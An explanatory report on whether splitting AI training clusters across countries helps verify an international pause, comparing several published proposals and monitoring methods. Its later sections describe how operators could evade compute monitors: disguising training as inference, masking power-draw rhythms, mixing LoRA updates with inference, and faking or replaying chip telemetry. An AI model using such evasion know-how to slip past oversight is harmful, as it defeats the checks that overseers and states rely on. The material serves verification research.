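# Split custody of AI clusters as a way to monitor a pause in AI training

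## What is split custody of an AI cluster, and what must a pause agreement check?

Split custody of an AI cluster means placing the hardware for one AI training run in several countries, so that each holds only part of it. The idea matters mainly for a pause agreement, in which states agree to stop some or all training of more capable AI for a time. States that sign one will want verification, which means gathering and judging evidence that the others are keeping the agreement. Some people expect split custody to make verification easier, because several governments would each hold part of the hardware, while others expect it to make verification harder. Plans for slowing AI, such as *AI 2040: Plan A*, differ on whether to spread computing over many countries or gather it in a few places. Nuclear history includes some cases of shared custody that can serve as comparisons.

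### Clusters, training runs and inference

A modern AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. Chips run the model on a batch of examples, work out how each weight should change to make the output slightly better, and apply the changes. They then move on to the next batch, repeating the process many thousands of times. The whole process is called a training run. For the largest models, it takes weeks or months on many chips, whereas a single chip would need thousands of years.

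Developers therefore use a cluster, a large set of AI chips networked to work on one task, in one data center or several. Usually, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes its own share of the examples. The groups then combine their updates to the model so that every copy stays the same. If the groups are at separate sites and exchange these updates over a network, this is distributed training, and the updates are synchronization traffic.

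Inference means running a trained model to answer requests, without changing its weights. Each request occupies a modest group of chips for seconds or minutes, and groups serving different customers don't need to communicate with each other. But largely the same chips can be used for training, so a data center could switch from inference to training a new model from one day to the next, and the building would look the same from outside.

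### Owner, operator and host

Several parties can have some control over the same chip. The owner has legal title to it and can sell it. The operator is the company or project that runs the software, and so knows best what the chip is computing. The host is the state where the site is located. Its police can enter the building, its regulators can read the electricity meter, and it can cut the power if necessary. Custody here means physical possession of the hardware, regardless of who owns it or runs its software.

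When a company trains a model in its own building in its own country, the developer, chip owner and host don't need to be distinguished. Cloud computing already separates these roles, since a developer in one country can rent chips from a firm in a second country that keeps them in a third. Under split custody, a single training run also has several hosts at once.

In a hypothetical case, a company from country A is training one model on a cluster spread over four sites, one each in countries A, B, C and D. A and B are rivals, C is A's ally, and D is neutral. The company is the operator at all four sites. The chips might belong to it or to local firms that rent them out.

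Each of the four sites draws 250 megawatts, so the whole cluster draws a gigawatt. The common unit for computing power on this scale is the H100-equivalent, which is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. If an H100 takes about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the servers, networking and cooling, each site could run roughly 180,000 H100s and the four together a little over 700,000. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the real figure in H100-equivalents would be higher.

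Then the four states agree to a pause. The training run has to stop, but the buildings, the chips and the cables between them stay in place.

### What a pause forbids and what it still allows

There is no standard text for a pause agreement. One version might ban any training run above a set number of arithmetic operations, and another might ban training any model more capable than those that already exist. The operations rule is easier to check because operations can be counted. A capability rule depends on tests, which are not yet good enough. According to the *Summary* (2026) of verification mechanisms from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, AI capabilities are still ahead of evaluators' ability to measure them.

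A cap on training runs may also fail to stop AI progress, since someone with a better algorithm can get a more capable model out of the same permitted amount of computing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, names computing power, algorithms and data as the main inputs to AI progress. A lasting halt would need to cover all three. The paper catalogs 28 possible ways to verify limits on research, without recommending which research to ban. Split custody would do little to verify such limits, because it applies to large hardware and a researcher can try out an idea on a few dozen chips.

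Most pause proposals still allow inference, and they usually allow safety research, such as studying existing models to find out how they fail. The verifier therefore has to tell permitted uses of the chips from forbidden ones. Verification would be easier if a pause meant switching everything off, because B could then check A's compliance with a satellite and a thermal camera. Safety research makes permitted uses harder to distinguish because some of it involves training. For example, a researcher may retrain an existing model slightly to see whether a fault goes away.

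Evidence of a violation must also arrive within the response window, which is the time a state has to act after a rival secretly breaks the pause. Later evidence may settle who was to blame, but it comes too late to protect anyone.

### The checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest breakdown of what an agreement must check. It is a working paper by researchers at RAND and elsewhere that draws on the existing literature and 18 expert interviews. It considers a wide range of rules, such as requiring developers to test whether a model can help with weapons of mass destruction before releasing it widely. A pause is a blunter rule, but it raises the same questions. The paper covers only large-scale computing, which it defines as thousands of AI chips in use for several months.

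The scheme starts with a party declaring what it has and what it is doing, preferably through technology that keeps the details confidential. The verifier then tests whether the declaration is true and complete. A data center reported under the agreement is a declared site.

| Check | Who declares what | What the verifier must establish | In the four-country case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and output histories | The developer reports a model and how it produced it | The declared use really took place as described | The "inference" at the site in D is inference |
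| Evaluations | The developer reports the model's properties | The model, data and code comply with the rules | The model in service is one that the pause permits |
| Compute accounting | The data center reports its large users and what they used | No large use of a known site is missing from the report | No part of the 250 megawatts in C goes to secret training |
| Data center detection | The state reports the large clusters on its territory | No large undeclared cluster exists | There is no fifth site |

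A company that cheats has to get past at least one of these checks. Suppose it keeps training and reports the work as inference. The check on output histories should catch this. For example, the verifier could rerun a sample of the logged requests on a trusted machine and find that the answers don't match.

A company's report may also be true but incomplete. Compute accounting has to detect what was left out, even when it is a small share of the total. Five thousand H100s running for several months meet Baker and colleagues' definition of large-scale computing, yet they would make up less than 3 percent of one site in the example. A verifier who can account for only about 90 percent of a site could therefore miss a sizable secret project.

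The company could also follow the agreement at all four declared sites and train somewhere else. Baker and colleagues include large, decentralized collections of chips in data center detection, as well as hidden data centers. Decentralized collections matter here because an operator that has learned to train one model across distant sites may not need a large hidden building.

For gathering the evidence they describe six layers, each of which, fully built, could verify compliance by itself:

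- security features inside the chips, which could log traces of what the chips do
- network taps, devices that copy or measure the data passing through a cable for a monitor
- analog sensors, such as power meters
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The methods that rely on people could start with little preparation, though how well they work depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until much more research and development is done.

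Other assessments are somewhat more optimistic. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, concludes that verifying rules on AI in data centers looks possible within a few years, given serious effort. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a discussion for the Carnegie Endowment, Leicht and Singer (2026) call the science of verification nascent. These views are compatible, since none of them identifies a step known to be impossible and all describe equipment and methods that still need a lot of work.

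*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, 2026) sorts the methods more coarsely, into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treats the three as complementary. Oversight, in the ordinary sense, means people and institutions, such as auditors, inspectors and protected whistleblowers, who also appear in the UN's scientific brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Proof can be mathematical. An article in Lawfare describes how one party can run an agreed program on its private data and show the other that the right program ran on the right data, without revealing the data. Infrastructure means the physical plant, including the chips, cables and power supply. Split custody bears mostly on infrastructure-based verification, since the plant is on the host's soil, but it also affects whose inspectors can enter.

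### The claim and the worry

The first argument for split custody is that ordinary inspections depend on the host's permission. When B's inspectors visit a data center in A, A decides when they come and which rooms they see, and it can send them home. With split custody, a quarter of the cluster is on B's own territory. B can post its own engineers there around the clock, under its own laws, to read the meters, count the chips, and measure what goes in and out on the cables. It doesn't have to believe A's reports or wait for an international body to agree on a visit.

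The other hosts can do the same. If the company tried to resume the forbidden run on all four sites, synchronization traffic would have to cross borders again, with a government at each end of every link. The run would stay secret only if A, B, C and D all failed to notice it or kept quiet, and B has a strong reason to report it. A could not easily continue alone, because three quarters of the hardware is out of its reach. A host that saw something wrong could switch off its own site within minutes, long before diplomats agreed on what had happened. On this view, split custody gives the verifier both evidence and leverage, and the verifier is the state with the strongest motive to use them.

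One concern is that split custody multiplies the work of monitoring and divides responsibility for it. Four sites have four perimeters, chip stocks, sets of staff and legal systems instead of one, plus the cables between them. Each of these is a place where chips can go missing or someone can tamper with a sensor. Each host also sees only part of the activity, so a pattern that would look suspicious across the whole cluster may look ordinary in any one quarter of it. The hosts, especially A and B, may be unwilling to pool their data.

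Suppose inspectors do find forbidden training at the site in C. C can say that it only provides the land and electricity, and that the company runs the software. The company can say that it followed C's rules. A can say that the site is outside its territory, and the chips' owner, if it is another firm, can say that it only rents them out. These arguments use up the time allowed for a response. C is also A's ally and might prefer not to investigate closely.

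Split custody also raises strategic fears. Hosting gives B a 250-megawatt site full of advanced chips, which it could seize on the day the pause collapses. And a project that has to work across four countries will get good at training over long distances, which is the skill a cheater would need to train across many small undeclared sites.

### Where the politics stands in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no pause agreement exists, and most proposals under discussion ask for less than a pause. In July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The published text carries 1,171 signatures, and by mid-September Leicht and Singer put the number at nearly 1,400. The signatories want to be able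 to slow down if that becomes necessary, but they do not call for a pause now. They say that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the means of slowing down together are missing.

The heads of the companies followed on September 12. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay arguing for a slower pace, and within nine hours Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed it (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). They were endorsing a direction more than committing to a limit. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan has three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments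 to the extent that their compliance can be verified. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei also argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's. A verified agreement with China is the obvious way to let them slow down further, so verification matters even to people who don't want a full stop.

Amodei's November 30 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In *AI*, the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) summarizes the concrete steps that came with the essay. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and it is delaying its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

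The US government has shown no interest in going further. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists President Trump's resistance, competition and the pursuit of profit among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. On September 29 six AI firms signed a voluntary accord with Trump at the White House that deals with internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

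*Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to resume official AI talks. The two governments had held none since 2024, when they declared that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. China's foreign ministry dismissed the American companies' September appeals as "fearmongering". In the Carnegie discussion, Singer attributes this response to the current rivalry and thinks it may change if Chinese companies start to see dangerous behavior in their own models.

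A summit in Washington later that month produced a channel for handling AI-related incidents but no major breakthrough, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the next exchange in the new dialogue was due by November. On November 17 it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

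Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Afterwards the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That understanding concerns the use of AI in war, not the training of models. By November 28, neither government had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

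## Which plans spread AI computing across countries, and which gather it in few places?

The main plans that spread AI computing across countries aim to stop one state from taking over the hardware, or to let a rival destroy it. The plans that gather it in few places mostly aim to make inspection easier. Nobody seems to have published a plan that spreads computing so that the host countries can monitor one another, although that is the chief argument for split custody.

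All these plans start from a world in which most of the hardware is in the United States, which hosted almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters as of May 2025, according to a report by the Carnegie Endowment. *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 President Trump was looking to ban US firms from building AI data centers in other countries.

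### Spreading sites so that no member can take over

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. He presents the proposal as his best guess and says its specifics are almost certainly wrong. The project would make a pause easier because members would ban all training of the most capable models outside it, so it could stop for a few months without a competitor overtaking it. MacAskill thinks even a pause that short could be hugely valuable.

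The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share sensitive intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply chain. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later. Half of the data centers would be in the United States, and the rest would be spread over the other eight countries. If those eight had equal shares, each would have about 6 percent of the total.

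He gives practical reasons for the American half. It makes the project more attractive to Washington, and electricity in the US is generally cheaper and easier to expand. Much of the remaining design limits the power this gives the US. Every data center has a shutdown switch that the leaders of all the founding members can access. If the technology allows, the project also encrypts the model's weights and gives each founder a part, and unlocking them requires the consent of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The US would therefore need five other founders to unlock the weights, and six others could unlock them over its objection. The shutdown switches and the encryption both address the fear that the US will take full control of the data centers once the project has created AGI.

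MacAskill models the AGI project on Intelsat, a consortium that a small group of countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Its members voted in proportion to their investment, and the United States began with a majority. Under his plan, the US would have 52 percent of the equity and the other founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, including non-members that agree to stop training frontier models. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent, though companies would get no votes. The US could therefore settle most questions alone, but major decisions, such as releasing the weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders.

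MacAskill's plan comes closest to split custody. He wants the project to fund training runs three or even ten times larger than would otherwise happen. A run that used all of the project's computing would have to use sites in more than one country, and hosts other than the US would hold half of the hardware. Those hosts could switch off their own sites, which would give them some of the leverage that split custody is meant to provide.

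But they would all be American allies. China would host nothing under the founding arrangement, so the project wouldn't let the US or China see the other's training. It also wouldn't do much to verify the ban on outside training, because a company or state that broke the ban would be using chips the project doesn't hold. A switch in the project's own data centers has no effect on those chips, and members would still need another way to find them. MacAskill also says that including more governments could make it harder to keep the weights secure.

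A shutdown switch that waits for a stop signal may fail if the host unplugs the cable that carries it. The host also has the building, the chips and as much time as it needs to tamper with them. A more robust switch would require regular permission to continue, so that cutting the cable would stop the chips. *AI 2040: Plan A* includes such a switch.

### Auditing existing chips and exposing new ones to destruction

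Plan A is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down. The forecasting group AI Futures Project published it in July 2026, and the group's announcement, *AI 2040*, presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the deal, development continues until the mid-2030s, then pauses at systems about as capable as the best human experts. In the scenario, superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

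Plan A both gathers and spreads computing, for different purposes. The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to its text, explains the gathering in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips and locate all the existing ones. They then move the chips into licensed data centers, called whitesites, where the other side's auditors check that the monitoring equipment is in place and that nobody has tampered with it. Other auditors work in the chip factories and check that new chips go to whitesites. The plan predicts that only a small share of the chips will be missed.

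This arrangement gives American auditors the right to enter a Chinese whitesite, and the US doesn't have to hold any of the hardware. But China has to know where its own chips are. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, worries about this in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026. If smugglers have brought in chips that Beijing can't trace, China may be unable to prove its good faith even if it wants a deal, because the US would suspect that the missing chips were in a secret project.

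Besides using auditors, Plan A requires companies to publish what happens on their research clusters, with real-time logs, while the data centers that serve customers stay private. Kokotajlo prefers this to relying on government auditors who visit every month or so, because a company could do as it liked between visits. A small team of auditors might also mistake dangerous training for harmless safety research, since telling them apart takes expertise. Rival companies have that expertise and a motive to complain.

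For data centers built after the deal begins, Kokotajlo suggests that the US build in Mongolia, which borders China, and that China build in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each power could send forces across a land border to seize the other's new data centers. He presumes that the staff would destroy their chips rather than let an enemy capture them. Either way, the owner would lose the new hardware without anyone firing missiles at data centers in Northern Virginia, close to Washington.

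He wants the new hardware to be easy to destroy because a failed slowdown could otherwise be worse than none. Suppose that the leading developers are a year away from superintelligence when the deal is signed in 2029. If it breaks down in 2033, they will have far more computing than before and might reach superintelligence in only a month. Destroying all the hardware built since 2029 would put both sides roughly back where they started. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the plan's own analysis gives the agreement roughly a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

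The other way to make the new data centers vulnerable is through the chips. An American chip would need to keep receiving a code from China to work, and a Chinese chip would need one from the US. Each country could then disable the other's new hardware without sending troops. In a written summary of the interview, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) say the codes and the foreign siting could be used separately or together. Kokotajlo recommends both. Putting a data center within reach of an army is crude but hard to fake, whereas someone might find a way around the codes.

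This would pass custody to a third country without necessarily dividing it, so it isn't quite split custody. An American company could train a model entirely in Mongolia, with one host and no traffic between countries. Because China wouldn't be the host, it would get its information from auditors and published logs, just as it would if the site were in Texas.

Host countries might also learn some of what happens in the data centers. When the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, doubted that Canadians would accept Chinese data centers that were built to be destroyed, Kokotajlo replied that the planners could pick another country, such as Mongolia, which has no AI industry and may fear being left out. In return for hosting, Mongolia might get transparency into the data centers and perhaps own a share of them. Of these plans, this one comes closest to giving hosts a monitoring role, but Kokotajlo offers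 the transparency as a way to win their consent. Alexander likewise treats hosting data centers as one of the benefits countries get for following the rules.

### Whether the threat to destroy would hold

Kyle Corbitt, whom the newsletter writer thezvi quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, shares Rodriguez's doubt. He can't imagine Canadian voters allowing thousands of Chinese data centers, especially if Canada was chosen because the US could easily attack data centers there. thezvi doesn't think this is an especially hard part of the plan, provided the economics work. Friedman objects more broadly that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, though they are sovereign states with their own interests.

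Friedman also thinks that exposed data centers could make a crisis more dangerous, because they would be valuable hostages and a false alarm could lead to seizure, sabotage or a preemptive attack. But a country would gain less by moving first than it would with nuclear weapons. A nuclear first strike may destroy the weapons that the other side would use to retaliate, whereas seizing China's data centers in Canada would not make US data centers in Mongolia any safer. The owner faces more serious pressure, since a government that expects to lose its data centers soon has a reason to start the forbidden training run while it still can.

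Rodriguez raised a different objection, which she credited to the researcher Tom Davidson. If the US destroys China's new data centers, China can destroy America's in return. The more the American economy depends on AI, the more this would hurt it, so China might cheat, believing the US won't respond. Kokotajlo agrees that the loss would be huge and thinks it should be, because he wants governments to destroy each other's computing only to stop something they fear more than that loss, not over a tariff.

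That leaves a wide range of violations for which the threat is too large. Kokotajlo gives the example of a Chinese company that develops a way for AI systems to keep learning on the job, which might also break existing safety techniques. The US asks China to stop the work, but China's regulator decides that it is safe. He imagines the US responding with tariffs, extra controls or other diplomatic pressure. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for lacking decision procedures, which a case like this would need. A country might also cheat on a pause in small steps, none of them alarming enough for a rival to sacrifice its own data centers.

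### Gathering chips so that monitors can watch them

MIRI's draft agreement, from November 2025, is much closer to a full pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The upper limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the limit.

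The coalition would locate existing chips, consolidate them in a few declared sites, and track new chips as they leave the factory. It would find the existing chips through supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, electricity monitoring, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Monitors at the sites would first determine whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialized, and frontier training takes thousands of them. Gathering the chips therefore directly serves verification, unlike the choice of sites in MacAskill's project or Plan A's foreign data centers.

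Scher and colleagues want the agreement to support independent efforts by the US and China to check compliance, so the two would not have to rely on a shared inspectorate. Article X of the draft treaty published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* spells out one way to do this. Each party may use its "national technical means", the arms control term for satellites and other intelligence systems that a state operates itself. The other parties must not interfere with these systems or deliberately hide things from them. This approach does include mutual monitoring, but it relies on inspections and each state's own intelligence.

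The drawback of a big consolidated site is that a host that expelled the monitors could pass the training limit before most governments had met to discuss it. In training, an H100 performs roughly 400 trillion useful operations per second, so a run of 10^24 operations would take 2.5 billion chip-seconds. One of the 250-megawatt sites in the four-country example, with 180,000 H100s, could in principle finish it in about four hours. A real run would be less efficient but still wouldn't take long.

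Splitting the cluster wouldn't solve this, because each of the four hosts would have enough chips to break a limit of 10^24 operations on its own, without any synchronization traffic crossing a border. Split custody can only prevent a run that is too big for any one host's share. It therefore suits a pause on only the largest runs better than one as strict as MIRI's, unless each host gets a far smaller share or the monitors can disable the chips. Scher and colleagues rely on export controls and ordinary international pressure, such as sanctions, with the option of disrupting a dangerous project if those fail.

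They acknowledge that the US would also give up its technological lead, that the inspections might leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would lose money. They consider these risks smaller than those of racing toward superintelligence.

### One site run by everyone

Rival governments could put all their training chips in one place and run them together, as European states run the CERN physics laboratory. A commentator on Plan A suggested this as an alternative to two competing sets of data centers. Inspectors would have a single place to watch, and every partner would already have people inside. The partners also wouldn't need to publish their research for the whole world to check, which would help keep dangerous methods from spreading. Countries besides the US and China could also join.

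The partners' main task would then be governing a shared project rather than monitoring each other. They would have to agree on what to train and when to stop, and settle disputes without returning to separate projects. Their scientists would learn from each other daily, and any government might be tempted to use the best ideas in a secret project of its own. The state that hosted the site would also physically hold all the training chips, so neither the US nor China would be happy to have it in the other's territory. A neutral country might be acceptable to both, though it would need a good deal of protection from both.

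Partners in a joint site share oversight, but only the host has custody. Even with staff in the control room, the other partners may be unable to stop the host from locking them out. MacAskill's shutdown switches or Plan A's codes could reduce this danger without requiring several sites, which weakens the argument that hardware must be spread out to keep one state from using it alone.

### Foreign inspectors in national companies

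Whole-lab inspection, a proposal from August 2026, puts foreign inspectors inside national companies. The companies keep their chips, and no government shares custody. In the four-country example, B's inspectors would work inside A's company instead of watching a quarter of the company's cluster from B's territory.

This could give B a better view of what the company is trying to do. A host can count chips and measure electricity, but plans, code and conversations among researchers are at the company. But A can end the access, and it could also leave the inspectors in the building while it moved the forbidden work elsewhere. Kokotajlo's worry about auditors also applies, since inspectors who may ask only certain questions, or see only certain parts of the work, could be misled.

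### The missing case for monitoring through hosts

The argument for split custody holds only if one training run depends on hardware in several countries and at least one host is a rival with a strong reason to report cheating. None of these plans meets both conditions. MacAskill's project could meet the first, but its founding hosts are allies. Plan A includes rivals but puts the new data centers in third countries. Under MIRI's agreement and whole-lab inspection, rivals can check on each other, but neither holds the other's chips.

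The most likely reason is the danger that a rival host would seize the chips. The US has spent years restricting China's access to advanced chips and would be reluctant to deliver them. Plan A avoids this danger by siting the hardware where a rival can reach it but does not possess it. Inspection rights also avoid it, and they cost less than moving data centers. Split custody would be worth the trouble as a means of monitoring only if a host could learn something that a resident inspector could not, or would be much harder to shut out.

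| Design | Number of sites | Who holds the hardware | Who sees it | Stated reason for the siting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's project | Several, half of them in the US | The founding members, as hosts | Member governments, through the project's board | US support and cheaper power; the switches guard against a US takeover |
| Plan A, existing chips | Many licensed data centers | The US and China, mostly at home | The other side's auditors; the public sees research logs | To let each side audit the other |
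| Plan A, new data centers | Several, in countries such as Mongolia and Canada | Third countries, as hosts | Auditors and the public, and perhaps the hosts | To let a rival destroy them with little bloodshed |
| MIRI's draft agreement | A few declared sites | The host of each site | Coalition monitors | To make chip use easier to verify |
| Single joint site | One | One host, with joint management | All the partners | To leave only one place to monitor |
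| Whole-lab inspection | No change | National companies, in their home countries | Foreign inspectors | None, since the chips stay where they are |

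## What can a host country see of the buildings, power and chips on its soil?

A host country can see, without anyone's permission, that a data center exists, how much electricity it takes from the grid, and roughly how many chips arrived there. It can see little of what the chips are computing unless the operator cooperates. *Verification for International AI Governance* says that satellites and intelligence work can reveal the broad outlines of a rival state's investment in computing and power, but can't reliably reveal the details of its computations. A host is better placed than a rival because it also controls customs, building inspections and usually the grid.

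| Source, from least access to most | What it shows | What it can't show | How the host gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | Buildings, cooling equipment and waste heat | The number of chips inside, or their work | By default, like any state with satellites |
| Grid supply and cooling | Whether the site is on, and how hard it is running | The purpose of the work | By default, if the site uses the public grid |
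| Customs and delivery records | How many chips arrived officially | Smuggled chips, or chips that left unrecorded | By default |
| Chip counts, cameras and seals | Whether the declared chips are still in place | The chips' work | A raid under its own laws; regular access by permit, contract or treaty |
| Staff on the floor | Moved equipment and unusual orders | Software that the staff can't open | Local workers by default; regular interviews by contract or treaty |
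| Readings from the machines | Patterns that can separate training from inference | Well-disguised or very small training jobs | By contract or treaty |

### From satellite images to the server room

Baker and colleagues treat satellite and infrared images as a supplement to their six layers of verification, because a determined state could put a data center underground, underwater or inside what looks like another kind of building. But hiding it would involve more people, any of whom might talk. For a declared site, the images are most useful to the other hosts, who can use them to check D's claim that the site is off.

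D itself can monitor the electricity supply, since nobody can take 250 megawatts from a public grid without the grid company noticing. A private power plant beside the data center would get around this, and D would then have to watch the fuel supply instead. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that US developers are building such plants faster than their peers in most other major economies.

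The pattern of power use can also help D tell training from inference. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a large load that stays fairly steady from hour to hour, while inference varies with incoming requests. Training chips also tend to reach peak power together. An earlier study, which *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) summarizes, found that training leaves about 3 percent of the power capacity spare, against 21 percent for inference. But an operator who knew that D was watching for this could make the two harder to tell apart, for example by giving the chips bulk inference jobs at quiet times.

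Customs records give D a starting figure for the number of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips instead of hoping to find secret data centers. The supply chain is narrow enough to monitor, and distributed training may let many small sites act as one. Smuggling is the main weakness. Brookings notes that an H100 is easy to carry, whereas the much larger Cerebras WSE-3 is harder to steal. D could catch some smuggling by comparing its records with the chipmakers' sales, but it would need help from the states where the chipmakers are based.

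D's building inspectors can also look for hidden rooms while the site is being built, which is much easier than doing so once the walls are closed and the servers are running. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, does something similar when it checks a plant's design during construction. Baker and colleagues suggest using the same practice for data centers.

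Once the site is open, inspectors can count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart say this could start immediately, since it requires access but no new technology. Data centers already have security cameras, and a monitor would add tamper-evident ones, along with seals that show whether anyone has opened a server. D's police could raid the site without a treaty, but they would see only what was there that day. For continuous monitoring, D would have to write access into the site's permit or contract, or get it through the pause agreement.

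Local staff can fill some of the gaps. Electricians and maintenance workers may notice that someone has moved racks or disconnected a camera, but they rarely know what the chips are computing. The people who do know may all be in A, because a company could run D's site remotely without sending any of its researchers there. Baker and colleagues count between 287 and 1,254 contributors listed on each of the papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini, but they expect automation to reduce the number of people involved, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers.

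### Telling training from inference

None of this makes it possible to tell permitted from forbidden work on the same chips. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a general form of this problem, in which states want to limit a military technology without losing its civilian uses.

Training and inference differ physically. Inference only runs the model forward, from input to output. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change the weights and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. An optimizer update then applies the changes. In a large training run, thousands of chips do this at the same time and then exchange results, so the whole site's power use rises and falls about once a second.

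Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a building's electricity supply could detect this rhythm. They had no measurements from a real data center, so they simulated one in which power falls by about 30 percent while the chips exchange results. The rhythm drifts because every chip waits for the slowest one, so an overheating chip can slow the whole run. To handle this drift, they used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches that splits the power record into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures the strength of each rhythm in each piece, and looks for a strong rhythm that changes only gradually.

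With five minutes of readings, this method caught at least 96 percent of training runs that the operator hadn't tried to hide, and it raised a false alarm in 1 percent of cases without a large run. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. A billing meter that records a total every 15 minutes is too slow to show the rhythm, but D could clamp a faster meter onto the site's supply cable. Such a meter is the only instrument for separating training from inference that a host could install without entering the building.

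The researchers also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only one, making some training steps much larger than others, worked well. In its strongest form, it hid the run in 73 percent of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the detection method still caught 87 percent of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand. In a test on a small model, hiding the rhythm also took 93 percent more computing to get the same result.

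These are good results for such a simple instrument, but they depend on the simulation being realistic, particularly for inference, which the researchers modeled without checking against real measurements. An operator could smooth out the load with batteries, and D would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips. Some innocent work, such as processing documents in bulk, may have a similar rhythm. Small training jobs that the pause allows for safety research would have one too, and the meter's readings wouldn't show whether a job was within the rules.

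Small forbidden jobs might also escape notice. The method caught every run in tests where training took as little as a fifth of the load, which would be 36,000 H100s at the site in D. A secret project with 5,000 chips would take a far smaller share of that site's load than training did in any of those tests.

### Measuring individual chips

Readings from individual chips could reveal smaller jobs. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine measurements that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. They sampled these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, and trained a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples, to tell training from everything else. It was right 98.2 percent of the time. Over five rounds, they devised 20 ways to disguise training and improved the classifier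 in response. On disguises it hadn't seen, its average accuracy was 92 percent, but it caught the hardest one only 43 percent of the time.

The disguised training that was hardest to detect used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on to a finished model, and mixed the brief updates with ordinary inference. Nobody would train a large new model from scratch this way, but a company might use it to improve an existing one. This gap would matter less under a pause that bans only the largest runs than under one that bans all improvement.

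The more basic weakness is that the operator's own software reports the measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, note that the operator could invent them or replay a recording of permitted work. The monitor could instead send a chip puzzles and time its answers, since a busy chip responds more slowly. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) examines this method for chips and computers that the monitor doesn't trust, but the method shows only roughly how busy the chip is.

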